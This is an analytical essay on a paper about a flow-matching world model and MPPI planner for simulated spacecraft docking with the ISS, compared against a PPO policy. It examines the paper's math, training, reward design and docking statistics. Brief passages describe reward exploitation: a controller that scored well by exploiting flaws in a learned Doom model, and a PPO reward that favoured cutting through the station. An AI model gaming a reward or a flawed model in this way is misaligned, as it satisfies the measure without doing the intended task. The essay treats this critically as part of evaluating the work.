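
To make a prediction, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted velocity backward until τ reaches 0. Flow-matching models normally do this in dozens of small steps, but OWM does it in one because the planner needs thousands of predictions for each decision.

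### One step returns only the average

Eddy and colleagues write that OWM produces a distribution over possible futures when noise is sampled repeatedly, and that the spread of the resulting predictions measures the model's uncertainty. But a model trained with the loss printed in their paper does not produce such a distribution in one step.

A network trained on squared error learns the average of all the targets that occur with the same input. At τ = 1, the input is the noise ε itself. It contains no information about Δz, because the program pairs noise and data at random. The ideal network therefore outputs

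f(ε, 1, h) = ε − E[Δz | h]

where E[Δz | h] is the average change that follows the history h. A full step back from noise subtracts this velocity from the starting point:

ε − (ε − E[Δz | h]) = E[Δz | h]

The noise cancels out, so every draw gives the same prediction.

*One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models* (Frans, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in image generation. From pure noise, even a perfectly trained flow-matching model points toward the average of its dataset, so a single step produces that average. OWM's average is more useful because it covers only the changes that follow a particular history.

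A simple example shows what the missing steps would do. Suppose the change is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One step always returns 0, a change that never occurs. With two half-size steps, the first takes the noise ε to ε/2. A positive value is now more likely to come from a mixture containing +1, so the ideal velocity depends on the noise. The second step ends at tanh(ε), which is 0.76 for ε = 1 and −0.76 for ε = −1. More steps bring the results closer to +1 and −1.

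Flow matching usually produces curved paths from noise to data, even though the lines between individual pairs of noise and data are straight, as Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*. The network learns the average velocity at each point, so even a perfectly trained network would usually follow a curved path. Eddy and colleagues, however, describe flow-matching paths as nearly straight, which would make one large step safe.

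A real network would make small errors in reproducing ε, so OWM's one-step predictions would still vary a little from draw to draw. The size of that variation need not match the range of possible futures. But it could still grow in unfamiliar scenes, so the mismatch alone does not rule out using the variation as an alarm.

### How shortcut models avoid the problem

Frans and colleagues give the network one more input, the size of the step it is about to take, and train it so that one large step ends where two half-size steps would. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) writes this condition with noise running in the same direction as in OWM. For a network s and a step size d,

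s(x, τ, 2d) = ½·s(x, τ, d) + ½·s(x′, τ − d, d)

where x′ = x − d·s(x, τ, d) is the point that the first small step reaches.

This works because the target for the large step is where the small steps lead from the same noise. Each starting point then has one correct destination, so the model doesn't have to average several. In the coin example, a single full step would learn to send positive noise to +1 and negative noise to −1. Frans and colleagues start with steps of 1/128 and double the size seven times to reach a full step. They estimate that this adds about 16% to the training compute.

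Hafner and colleagues measured the effect of shortcut training in Dreamer 4 by scoring its generated Minecraft videos with the Fréchet video distance, which is lower when the videos are more like real ones. An early version scored 306 with 64 steps per frame. Cutting this to four steps made it eleven times faster but worsened the score to 875. Shortcut training brought the score back down to 329 at the same speed. Geng and colleagues instead train the network to predict the average velocity over a whole interval, so that one step can cover it.

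Eddy and colleagues discuss shortcut models as background to OWM, but their printed loss has no term that compares large and small steps, and the head receives no step size. They may have used such a term without printing it, and their released code would show whether they did.

If the printed loss is complete, steering probably suffers little. The simulated capsule obeys fixed laws of motion, so its future does not split at random into very different outcomes, and the average is a sensible prediction of a noisy reading. A Kalman filter also tracks an average, but it separately calculates how uncertain that average is, which OWM would not do.

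The paper's description of the noise level also contains a likely misprint. It says that τ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of all draws would then be negative and another 16% would be above 1, leaving only about a third in the range the paper defines. According to Hafner and colleagues' account of Dreamer 4, the usual choices are a uniform distribution and a logit-normal one, which squeezes normal draws into the range from 0 to 1. The paper may have left out the squeezing step. If it used a standard logit-normal distribution, only 1.4% of draws would be above 0.9, compared with 10% for a uniform one, and the head would have had little training near pure noise, where every one-step prediction starts.

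### Keeping the latent state informative

The flow-matching loss can be nearly zero even when the latent state contains no information about the flight. If the encoders gave every observation the same latent state, Δz would always be zero and x_τ would equal τ·ε, so the head could recover ε by dividing by τ. Researchers call this failure collapse.

OWM prevents collapse by training its decoders to recover the real observations. For each type of observation, the image and the motion readings, the decode loss is

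L_dec = (1/|S|) Σ ‖g(ẑ_t) − o_t‖²

where ẑ_t is the predicted latent state at step t, g is the decoder and o_t is the real observation. The sum covers a random selection S of the predicted steps, because decoding every image would take too much computation. No decoder could recover different images from identical latent states, so the encoders have to preserve the differences.

A second loss, which the team applies only to images, leaves out the prediction:

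L_rt = (1/T) Σ ‖g(z_t) − o_t‖²

Here z_t is the latent state that the encoder computes from the real image, and T is the number of steps. Without this term, the decoder could learn to compensate for habitual errors in the predictions and lose the ability to decode a correct latent state. The total loss is

L = L_flow + L_dec(image) + L_dec(state) + 10·L_rt

The team multiplied the last term by ten because it otherwise made up a negligible part of the total.

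The decode losses also favor average predictions. When a prediction varies at random, its expected squared error is the squared gap between the average prediction and the average outcome, plus the variance of the outcomes, plus the variance of the predictions, so training can reduce the error by making the predictions vary less. In images, squared error tends to blur edges whose position is uncertain.

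### Training on its own predictions

The simplest way to train a world model, called teacher forcing, is to give it the true past and train it to predict the next step. But during a long prediction, the model has to build on its own earlier predictions, which are always slightly wrong.

Small prediction errors add up quickly. Full thrust for a twentieth of a second changes the capsule's speed by 6.7 mm/s. If a network's prediction of every change were off by 0.5 mm/s in the same direction, after 64 steps its predicted speed would be off by 3.2 cm/s and its predicted position by about 5 cm, half the position error that docking allows. The errors also produce latent states unlike those in the training data, which can cause further errors.

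OWM begins with teacher forcing and phases it out over the first four passes through the data. After that, it trains entirely on its own predictions. Because attention reaches back only 32 steps, the second half of each 64-step prediction draws directly only on earlier predictions. The flow-matching loss alone would not correct an accumulated error, because adding the true change to a wrong starting point leaves the error in place. The decode losses penalize the error because they compare each prediction with the real observation.

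Dreamer 4 limits the buildup of errors in other ways. It adds a little noise to its past inputs so that it tolerates imperfect ones. Hafner and colleagues also found that predicting velocities, as OWM's head does, can cause subtle errors that build up from frame to frame. Predicting the clean latent state hardly changed the video score by itself, but also calculating the loss on that state improved the score from 326 to 151.

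The network in *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) predicts each future moment directly from the latest real observation and all the actions up to that moment, rather than from its previous prediction. Compared with a similar step-by-step model on four simulated tasks, it cut the time spent on predictions from 19.7 to 4.1 seconds and raised the average success rate from 85.8% to 90.5%. OWM's planner predicts 64 steps at a time, so it could benefit from the same change.

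The team trained OWM for 16 passes through the training data, each about an hour and a half long, and stopped when its error on the validation flights began to rise. To save time, the program did some of its arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If it also stored position readings this way, neighboring values near a port 20 m from the station's origin would be roughly 10 cm apart, which is as large as the position error that docking allows.

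### Where the design comes from

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber set out the modern form of the idea in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). In their system, one network compressed each image into a latent code. Another predicted the next code from the current code, the action and a running memory, and a tiny controller chose the actions. The prediction was a mixture of bell curves, so it could represent distinct futures. *On Learning to Think* (2015) had warned that a world model in a very noisy environment usually learns only the average of what it should predict.

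*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The controller earned a high score in the model, partly by exploiting flaws in the model's predictions that were absent from the real game. Making the predictions more random made these flaws harder to exploit. OWM's planner also searches for actions that score well in a learned model, and it would lack the protection of randomness if every draw from that model returned the same average prediction.

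The Dreamer series developed the approach further. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents its third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. At each step, one part of the network predicts the latent state from memory, and an encoder recomputes it using the new observation as well, much as a Kalman filter predicts and then corrects. Training brings the two estimates closer together. To prevent collapse, DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct its inputs, and it stops bringing the estimates closer once they are close enough.

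DreamerV3 describes a moment as a set of choices from fixed lists and predicts a probability for each option. In the coin example, it could give +1 and −1 a probability of one half each and then draw one. This gives it a real distribution from a single pass, without flow matching. OWM has no separate correction step and adds each new observation to the history that attention draws on.

Joint-embedding models compare the predicted latent state only with the encoding of the next real observation. They do not reconstruct images, so they do not have to reproduce details such as stars and clouds, but they need another defense against collapse. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) uses a regularizer, an extra loss that keeps the latent states varied. It projects them onto 1,024 random directions and penalizes any departure from a bell curve along each one, so identical states incur a large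 penalty. The network has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours.

OWM's software supports several such defenses as interchangeable parts, but the loss in the paper relies on reconstruction. This is useful for docking because OWM decodes its predictions into positions and velocities, and its planner needs only the port's coordinates and direction. LeWorldModel plans by comparing predicted latent states with the encoding of a goal image, so sending it to a new port would require a picture taken from the docked position.

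### What the prediction tests found

Eddy and colleagues compared OWM with a Dreamer-style model that they trained on the same task. OWM predicted both the capsule's motion and the images with lower error on the validation flights, and it had fewer parameters. The paper does not give the Dreamer-style model's size or report repeated training runs, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the advantage is.

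The tests also don't show whether OWM predicts the right range of outcomes. The team turned off random sampling during validation, so the scores measure only a single prediction for each step. The scores are based on squared error, which is lowest on average when the prediction is the true average. A random draw from the correct distribution would have twice that error on average. OWM's low error is therefore what we would expect if it predicts averages well.

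Sensor noise had a large effect on the motion predictions, with clearly higher errors in the non-cooperative setting however far ahead the model predicted. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. At a range of 100 m, the sensor's position error is 20 times larger in the non-cooperative setting, so its square is 400 times larger. If the team scored the predictions against noisy readings, as the training loss does, even a perfect model would show this difference. The noise also makes the effect of the thrusters harder to learn, because the sensor's velocity error of 3 cm/s is more than four times the change in velocity that full thrust produces in one step.

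OWM's image predictions were almost equally accurate in all three noise settings. This was expected, since none of the settings added noise to the camera images. The tests therefore didn't measure how well OWM would predict from images affected by grain, glare or a dirty lens.

The paper does not compare OWM with hand-written equations, which would be hard to beat at predicting the motion readings. Over 3.2 seconds, the tidal force shifts a capsule that is 100 m above the station by about 2 mm, and the Coriolis effect shifts one traveling at half a meter per second by about 6 mm. So a program that ignored orbital mechanics and used only Newton's laws would predict the capsule's path to within about a centimeter, given an accurate starting point.

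Predicting images is a better use of a neural network, but repeating the last frame would still be a useful baseline. When a capsule 100 m away approaches at half a meter per second, the station appears to grow by less than 2% in 3.2 seconds, so the last frame would often be nearly right. From 10 m away, the station would appear to grow by 19%, and a good prediction would improve on the last frame much more.

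## How the spacecraft chooses its thrusts

In the docking trials, OWM predicted what would follow a thrust, and a method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI) used those predictions to choose the thrusts. OWM and MPPI together are the planner. Eddy and colleagues compared the planner with a PPO policy, which makes no predictions in flight.

### One planning cycle

MPPI starts from a plan that lists a force and a torque for each of the next 64 steps. Forces and torques have three components each, so the plan contains 384 numbers. The program makes 128 copies of the plan and adds random numbers from a bell curve to each, so each copy is a slightly different way to fire the thrusters. Tomaswick describes OWM as dreaming up dozens of futures, which understates the number.

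OWM then predicts the flight that would follow from each copy. It encodes the recent observations once and predicts all 128 flights in parallel on the graphics processor, but it has to predict the 64 steps of each flight in order. One cycle takes 8,192 predicted steps. OWM decodes these predictions into positions, velocities, attitudes and rotation rates. The planner does not need to decode the predicted images. MPPI then gives each flight a score, R, based on how well it meets the aims of docking.

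The score of sequence k determines its weight:

w_k = exp(R_k / λ) / Σ_j exp(R_j / λ)

The new plan is the weighted average of all the sequences:

a* = Σ_k w_k · a_k

The number λ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the average favors the best sequences. Eddy and colleagues set it to 0.3. Suppose there were only three sequences, with scores of −1.0, −1.3 and −2.0. Dividing each score by 0.3 and taking the exponential gives 0.0357, 0.0131 and 0.0013, which add up to 0.0501. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. If the three sequences began with forward forces of 800, 200 and −400 newtons, the new plan would begin with their weighted average, about 610 newtons.

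At a temperature of 0.03, the best of the three would get more than 99.9% of the weight, even if its score came from a prediction error. At a temperature of 3, the weights would be 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27, and the plan would hardly improve. But the effect of the temperature depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten does the same as dividing the temperature by ten. Eddy and colleagues do not give the formula for the score or the size of the random numbers, so it is hard to tell from their temperature of 0.3 how selective the planner was.

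Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so an OWM error that raises or lowers every score equally doesn't affect the plan. Errors like this can arise because all 128 predictions start from the same noisy readings.

The capsule flies the first eight steps of the new plan without reacting to new sensor readings. OWM then takes in the recorded readings, and the cycle starts again. MPPI programs usually carry over the unused part of the plan (here 56 steps) to the next cycle, so the plan can improve over many cycles.

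MPPI needs only a score for each sequence, so it still works when the score jumps suddenly, for instance when a path touches the station. Methods that follow the slope of the score have trouble with such jumps. But MPPI averages sequences, so if one good sequence passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may go straight into it.

Others had already used MPPI with a learned model to plan. In 2017, Grady Williams and colleagues at Georgia Tech published the version of MPPI that Eddy and colleagues cite, and used it with a neural network to drive a small car at high speed on a dirt track.

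### Sending the capsule to another port

The planner uses the docking port only to score predicted flights. Three coordinates give the port's position, and a quaternion of four numbers gives its orientation. If an operator replaces the numbers for Harmony forward with those for Unity nadir, the same 128 predicted flights receive different scores, and the average shifts toward thrust sequences that lead to Unity.

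OWM itself receives no information about the port. A 400-newton push has the same effect over the next step wherever the capsule is headed, so the network doesn't have to learn anything new about the thrusters when the destination changes.

The score also has to keep the capsule from flying into the station. Eddy and colleagues write that it favors a collision-free approach, but they don't explain how a collision is detected. OWM's predicted motion readings don't show whether one has occurred. Every training flight ended on contact, so the network has no examples of what happens afterward, and its predicted path could pass through a module. Calculating the score therefore requires the station's shape from another source, most likely the 313 boxes the simulator uses to detect collisions.

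The planner can switch ports without retraining, perhaps partly because it already has a complete map of the station. If it relies on such a map, someone would have to make one before it could approach a dead satellite of unknown shape. The planner wouldn't get the map automatically from its camera images, because it scores only the predicted motion.

### How far ahead the planner looks

Eddy and colleagues do not say how long a planning step lasts, but it is probably 50 milliseconds, the same as a simulator step. OWM learned from recordings made at that interval, and the datasets that the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory published have "dt50ms" in their names. The planner's 64 steps also match the length of the predictions OWM made in training. If the planner held each thrust for a full second, it would look 64 seconds ahead, but OWM would have to predict 1,280 steps in a row, 20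 times as many as in training. The released code could confirm the step length.

The planner predicts 3.2 seconds ahead in steps of 0.05 seconds. Full thrust of 1,600 newtons accelerates the 12,000 kg capsule at 0.133 m/s², which changes its speed by 0.43 m/s and its position by 0.68 m in 3.2 seconds. A capsule moving at 2 m/s needs 15 seconds and 15 m to stop, so it could not stop within any of the 128 predicted flights.

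A short look-ahead is therefore safe only at low speed. A capsule coasting at v meters per second travels 3.2·v meters during the planner's 3.2-second look-ahead. At full braking, it needs v²/0.267 meters to stop. The two distances are equal at 0.85 m/s. Above that speed, when the planner first predicts that the coasting capsule will reach the port, the capsule is already too close to stop before it.

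The capsule has time to approach slowly, since even from 225 m away it needs to average only about 0.63 m/s to arrive within the 360 seconds allowed. But a score based on distance alone would favor higher speeds whenever the port was too far away to reach within the time the planner predicts. The score also has to limit speed well before the planner can predict the arrival, for example with a maximum speed that falls as the capsule gets closer.

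Turning raises the same problem. From rest, 3.2 seconds of full torque turn the capsule by about 7° around its slower axes and leave it rotating at 4.6° per second, nine times the docking limit. A quarter turn that ends at rest takes about 16 seconds. The capsule flies a single block of eight steps in 0.4 seconds, which is a long time near the port because full torque can change the rotation rate by 0.57° per second in that time, more than the docking limit.

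The planner also cannot steer around large obstacles by prediction alone. Full sideways thrust moves the capsule only 0.68 m within the look-ahead, while many of the station's modules are more than 4 m across. If a module is between the capsule and the port, none of the 128 predicted flights gets around it, and the planner would tend to stop in front of it unless the score guided the capsule along a longer route.

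The random changes to the plan move the spacecraft even less than full thrust does. If they are independent from step to step and typically half the maximum force, most of the pushes cancel out, and the predicted flights end only about 5 cm apart along each axis. The planner then has to build up a long, steady push over several cycles. Programmers often avoid this by smoothing the random numbers over time.

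A look-ahead of about three seconds can still be enough for docking. *mjorbit* (Zhang, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that adds orbital mechanics to MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics. In one example, a spacecraft controlled by MPPI docks with a target like the ISS, using 128 sequences, a 3.5-second look-ahead and a new plan ten times a second. According to the paper, large turns need a look-ahead long enough to include the braking.

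Their planner made its predictions with the physics simulator instead of a learned model. OWM's planner could also have used hand-written equations, because it scores only motion, which Newton's laws predict well over 3.2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that the paths of two colliding boxes, simulated with and without orbital gravity, separated noticeably only after about 12 minutes. Eddy and colleagues did not test MPPI with such equations, so it is unclear how much of the planner's success in the docking trials came from OWM and how much from planning ahead.

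### The policy trained by trial and error

The PPO policy receives 27 numbers at each step. Two give the date and time, thirteen are the same noisy motion readings that OWM gets, and twelve describe how far the capsule is from the correct state at the commanded port. The policy gets no camera images, and it can't average out the noise because it has no memory of earlier readings. Its network has three layers of 256 units, or about 140,000 parameters.

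PPO improved this network in rounds. In each round, the current policy flew 32 simulated capsules for 1,024 steps each, with some randomness in its thrusts. A second network, the critic, estimated the total reward to expect from each situation. If a thrust led to more reward than the critic had estimated, its advantage A was positive, and the algorithm made that thrust more likely. The quantity it tried to increase was

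min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 0.9, 1.1)·A)

where ρ is the new probability of the thrust divided by the old one, and clip keeps that ratio between 0.9 and 1.1. A good thrust therefore earns no further credit once it is 10% more likely than before. This keeps the new policy close to the old one, hence "proximal". The algorithm went through the data from each round 20 times and then discarded it.

The team needed many attempts to find a reward that taught the policy to dock. These are typical values of its parts, calculated from the formula in the paper:

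| Part of the reward | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Distance from the port | −0.40 at 100 m, −0.04 at 10 m |
| Speed | −0.01 at 1 m/s |
| Pointing error | −0.10 at 90° close to the port, about half as much far away |
| Rotation | −0.005 at 1° per second close to the port |
| Progress | +0.009 for each meter closer |
| Being at the port and pointing correctly | up to +1 |
| Effort | −0.10 at 1,600 newtons and 2,000 newton-meters |
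| Touching the station | −2 |
| Docking | +1,000, and the flight ends |
| Straying more than 750 m away | −1,000, and the flight ends |

The progress points are small, totaling less than one for a capsule that closes 100 m. But the capsule earns them while it is still moving, so the algorithm can easily connect them with the thrusts that caused them. Eddy and colleagues report that without these points, the policy trained for 20 million steps and learned to stay near the station but never to approach it.

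The docking bonus has to be large because the capsule also earns points for being at the port. A capsule that hovered there perfectly for 360 steps would collect 360 points. If the bonus were only 100 points, the capsule would score higher by hovering just outside the docking limits than by docking and ending the flight.

### The bonus that was too far away

The first PPO setup learned nothing from docking near the end of a long flight. Like most reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO counts later rewards for less. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its face value, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one. Eddy and colleagues began with γ = 0.995 and the simulator's own steps of a twentieth of a second, so a full flight took 7,200 steps. A reward at the end was then worth

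0.995⁷²⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶

of its face value. Even a bonus of 1,000 points would have added about two ten-trillionths of a point. The algorithm stored its sums in single precision, and adding so little to them changed nothing.

The team solved this by letting the policy choose a thrust only once a second. The simulated physics stayed the same, but a full flight now took 360 decisions. They also raised γ to 0.997 in the final version, which gives

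0.997³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.34

so a bonus of 1,000 points at the end counted as about 340 at the start. The longer steps did most of the work. With γ still at 0.995, the bonus would have counted as about 165 points, whereas raising γ without lengthening the steps would have left less than a millionth of a point.

The team could instead have kept the short steps and set γ to 0.99985, which also gives 0.34 over 7,200 steps. But a 0.05-second thrust changes the outcome of a six-minute flight so little that the algorithm would have had trouble estimating whether it helped. Eddy and colleagues note that earlier reinforcement learning work on docking also used one-second steps.

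Longer steps make control less precise during the final approach. With one-second steps, a capsule approaching at 0.5 m/s travels 0.5 m between decisions, five times the distance allowed at docking. The planner can specify a different thrust every 0.05 seconds and makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds.

PPO, by contrast, accounts for much later consequences during training. A common measure of how far ahead rewards count is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which for the final policy is 333 seconds, about a hundred times the planner's look-ahead. The policy predicts nothing in flight, but training has already adjusted its thrusts to consequences minutes away, such as needing to brake. The planner relies on its score to account for anything beyond 3.2 seconds, and Eddy and colleagues say they spent far less effort on tuning that score than on tuning PPO's reward.

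PPO's reward also had a serious flaw, because the policy could score higher by cutting through the station than by avoiding it. To help the policy learn, the team let training flights continue after a collision and deducted two points for each second of contact. Flying through a module for 20 seconds lost 40 points. Going around the station might take a minute (60 steps) longer, which would reduce the value of the docking bonus by about 16%, or up to 165 points. The docking trials counted any contact as a failure, so the reward partly trained the policy to do something that the tests penalized.

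### Half a million steps against 25 million

Eddy and colleagues say that the planner needed less simulated experience than PPO. CHIP calls this a spectacular leap in computing performance, reporting that OWM mastered docking in 500,000 iterations while reinforcement learning needed 25 million. Both counts match the paper, but they refer to different kinds of steps.

| | OWM | PPO |
|---|---|---|
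| Training steps | 500,000 | Up to 25 million |
| Length of one step | 0.05 seconds | 1 second |
| Simulated flying time | 6.9 hours | Up to 6,900 hours |
| Flights | About 100 | At least 69,000 for the full run |
| Who chose the thrusts | Scripted pilots | The policy being trained |
| Camera images | Yes | No |

PPO used up to 25 million steps, 50 times as many as OWM, and each step was 20 times as long, so it used up to 1,000 times as much simulated flying time. PPO made most of its progress in the first 5 million steps, but those still amount to 200 times OWM's flying time. The full total must be higher, because the 25 million steps don't include the runs the team used to tune the reward and the settings.

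OWM learned from less experience than PPO, but it did not necessarily take less computing to train. Generating its training data and training the network took about 30 hours on an H100. Eddy and colleagues give no training time for PPO, whose network is about 45 times smaller and whose simulator did not have to render images. In flight, OWM's planner needs far more computing than the PPO policy. Over a full 360 seconds, the planner makes 900 plans and predicts about 7.4 million steps, nearly 15 times as many as its training set contains, while the PPO policy runs its small network 360 times.

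The two networks also learned different things. PPO had to learn to dock by trying random thrusts, and a capsule that starts 100 m away and fires at random almost never reaches a port. OWM learned to predict from data that already included successful dockings by a scripted pilot. OWM did not copy the pilot, but the pilot's flights gave it data from the region near the ports, which PPO's capsules had to reach by trial and error. The pilot could get there because engineers wrote its rule and gave it the ports' coordinates.

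Good examples can greatly reduce the experience a network needs for training, even without a world model. In *Action Chunking with Transformers for Image-Based Spacecraft Guidance and Control*, Posadas-Nava, Scorsoglio and colleagues (2025) trained a network to copy 100 successful flights to the ISS, about 6,300 steps in total. The network predicts several commands at once from camera images and motion readings. Its flights started about 25 m from the port and ended 0.99 m away on average, compared with 1.39 m for a reinforcement learning policy that had far more training.

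It is unclear how many more training steps the rival policy needed than copying did. Posadas-Nava and colleagues mostly give 40 million steps for the rival policy, but give 610,000 in their introduction. They also count 63,000 training flights, which would come to about 4 million steps if those flights were as long as the 100 examples. By these figures, copying used between 100 and 6,000 times fewer steps, not counting the training of the reinforcement learning agent that produced the examples. Eddy and colleagues' comparison has no such omission, because their scripted pilots needed no training.

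Copying worked poorly when Posadas-Nava and colleagues spread the starting points more widely. Their network came within 2 m of the port in only 5% of flights. *Imitation learning-based spacecraft rendezvous and docking method with Expert Demonstration* (2026) argues that simple copying is inadequate for docking because it doesn't capture how states and commands depend on each other over a long approach. Its method, too, learns to predict sequences of commands. Planning may do better because a planner can search for a suitable thrust in a situation that no example covered, provided that its predictions still hold there.

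A fairer test would give PPO the same examples. Posadas-Nava and colleagues suggest starting reinforcement learning from a policy trained by copying, and Eddy and colleagues could have started PPO from a policy trained to copy the dock pilot's flights. They could also have tried an algorithm that keeps old flights and learns from them repeatedly, since PPO discards its data after each round and is known to need a lot of it. Either change would probably reduce the thousandfold gap in flying time.

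## What the docking trials showed

Eddy and colleagues flew each controller, the planner and the PPO policy, to each of the eight ports 50 times in the simulator, for 400 flights per controller. Every flight used the cooperative sensor setting, in which position readings are typically off by 5 cm.

A flight counted as a success if the capsule came within 1 m of the port and never touched the station. The capsule didn't have to slow down, point the right way or stop rotating, so this is a much looser standard than docking. The paper's methods section gives the distance as 0.5 m, but the reported success rates are for 1 m.

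The ranges in parentheses show how far chance could plausibly have shifted each rate.

| Port | Flights per controller | Planner | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony forward | 50 | 76% (63–86) | 0% (0–7) |
| Zvezda aft | 50 | 70% (56–81) | 0% (0–7) |
| Harmony, Rassvet and Pirs nadir | 150 | 53% (45–60) | 60% (52–67) |
| All training ports | 250 | 61% (55–67) | 36% (30–42) |
| Unity nadir | 50 | 48% (35–61) | 50% (37–63) |
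| Poisk zenith | 50 | 42% (29–56) | 0% (0–7) |
| Harmony zenith | 50 | 30% (19–44) | 0% (0–7) |
| All held-out ports | 150 | 40% (33–48) | 17% (12–23) |
| All eight ports | 400 | 53% (48–58) | 29% (25–33) |

PPO succeeded in 68% of flights to Harmony, 60% to Rassvet and 52% to Pirs, the three Earth-facing training ports. The planner succeeded in 53% of flights to these ports combined, a figure derived from its 61% average over all five training ports.

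The headline figures are averages over the eight ports:

(5 × 61 + 3 × 40) / 8 ≈ 53

(5 × 36 + 3 × 17) / 8 ≈ 29

The planner's whole lead over PPO comes from the four ports that do not face the Earth, where it succeeded in 109 of 200 flights and PPO succeeded in none. At the four Earth-facing ports, PPO succeeded in 115 of 200 flights and the planner in about 103, a difference that could be due to chance.

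The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals. For a success rate p over n flights, with z = 1.96, the two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For Harmony forward, p is 0.76 and n is 50, which gives a range of 63% to 86%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automated robot training, uses the same formula for sets of ten trials. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between 24% and 76%. With 25 successes in 50 flights, the range narrows to 37–63%, which is still too wide to rank the controllers at a single Earth-facing port. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot controllers, recommends at least 100 trials of a task before drawing conclusions about it.

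Over all 400 flights, the planner led by 24 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so luck in the test flights cannot explain the lead.

### Coming close and docking

The ranking reverses when the capsule also has to arrive properly. Under the full contact conditions, it must be within the simulator's docking limits on speed, attitude and rotation at its closest approach. On the training ports, the results were:

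| Standard | Planner | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m | 61% | 36% |
| Within 1 m, full contact conditions | 13% | 36% |
| Within 0.1 m, full contact conditions | 3% | 11% |

The last row uses the simulator's own definition of docking. By that standard, the planner docked in seven or eight of 250 flights and PPO in 27 or 28. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although neither controller docked often.

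PPO has the same rate in the first two rows, so nearly every PPO flight that came within 1 m arrived slowly, pointing the right way and hardly rotating. About four in five of the planner's flights that came that close failed at least one of these conditions.

The planner struggled mainly with the conditions other than distance. Eddy and colleagues report that it had the highest position-only success rate at every distance they tried, down to 0.1 m. PPO met the full conditions at 0.1 m in 11% of its flights, so its position-only rate there must be at least 11%. The planner therefore came within 0.1 m in more than 11% of its flights, but it met the full conditions in only 3%.

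The team introduced the looser standard because its early PPO policies could not meet the full conditions. The final PPO policy often met all of them except the strict distance limit, so the looser standard left out what that policy did best.

Other docking research shows a similar gap. *SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan et al., 2026) used PPO to steer a simulated vehicle floating on air bearings to within 10 mm of a target. The vehicle entered that zone in 91% of flights, and in 50% it spent at least a tenth of the flight there. But it never stayed for the 100 consecutive steps that counted as docking, because it tended to pass through without braking. The success rate could therefore be 91%, 50% or zero, depending on how success is defined.

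The 53% is not a rate of completed dockings, although Chip.pl presents it as one. The paper's abstract encourages this reading by calling the figure "docking success".

### Almost all at one port

The planner met the full conditions within 1 m in 13% of its 250 flights to the five training ports, which is 32 or 33 flights. It met them in 33 of its 50 flights to Harmony forward (66%), so none of its flights to the other four ports can have met them.

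At Harmony forward, 33 of the 38 flights that came within 1 m met all the conditions. At the other four training ports, none of the roughly 114 flights that came within 1 m met them all.

Eddy and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two controllers to tuning. They refined PPO's reward over many training runs so that the spacecraft would arrive slowly and point correctly. They spent far less effort on the planner's score, which gave more weight to avoiding the station than to pointing correctly. They expect the planner to succeed more often with heavier weights on attitude and rotation.

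This explanation is plausible but doesn't account for the difference between ports. If the score gave too little weight to pointing, there would probably be some good arrivals at every port, or few at any of them. Getting 33 in 38 at one port and zero in 114 at the others suggests a more systematic cause. For example, the score might handle the required attitude correctly only at Harmony forward, or the capsule might usually reach that port already turned the right way. A breakdown of which condition failed at each port would help distinguish between these causes.

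The trials could also count some good arrivals as failures, because they checked speed, attitude and rotation only at the moment of closest approach. A capsule that passed 20 cm from the port while rotating, then steadied itself at 60 cm, would fail the full conditions at 1 m even though it later met them.

The tuning explanation is easy to test because changing the score does not require retraining OWM. The team could adjust the score's weights on one set of flights, then repeat the trials on another. If the planner met the full conditions about as often as PPO, tuning would explain most of the gap.

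If better weights did not help, the next step would be to replace OWM with the simulator's physics and keep the rest of the planner unchanged. If the planner still arrived badly with perfect predictions, the fault would be in its score or its search. Otherwise, the fault would be in OWM's predictions.

New weights may not be enough, because full torque can push the spacecraft past the rotation limit in the 0.4 seconds between plans. The planner might also need to replan more often near the port, or make smaller random changes to its torques.

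### Hitting the station or flying away

The planner succeeded in 61% of its flights to the training ports and hit the station in 39%. On flights to the held-out ports, it succeeded in 40% and hit the station in 60%. The two rates add up to 100% in both groups, so every flight that avoided the station came within 1 m of the port, with at most one exception hidden by rounding.

Across all eight ports, the planner hit the station in about 188 of 400 flights (47%), and PPO hit it in about 142 (35%). Some of these hits might be near misses in reality, because the simulator surrounds slanted parts of the station with oversized boxes, but it used the same boxes for both controllers.

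Nearly every planner flight ended in either success or a collision, so the collision rate at each port was roughly 100% minus the success rate. The planner collided on 24% of flights at Harmony forward and 30% at Zvezda aft. Its collision rate averaged 47% across the three Earth-facing training ports and was 52% at Unity nadir, 58% at Poisk zenith and 70% at Harmony zenith.

Eddy and colleagues describe the planner's remaining failures as contact with the structure on the zenith approaches. Those approaches had the highest collision rates, but only 64 of the 188 collisions happened on them. About 97, more than half, happened on flights to the four Earth-facing ports. If only the zenith approaches were fixed, the planner would still hit the station in about 41% of its flights to the other six ports.

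Practically no flight ended with the capsule stuck, having neither touched the station nor reached the port. This is surprising because a planner with such a short look-ahead might be expected to get stuck in front of large modules. Instead, either the score guided the capsule around obstacles or the capsule ran into them.

Speed may explain many of the collisions, since above about 0.85 m/s the planner may detect an obstacle too late for the capsule to stop. Its speed at each contact would show how often this happened.

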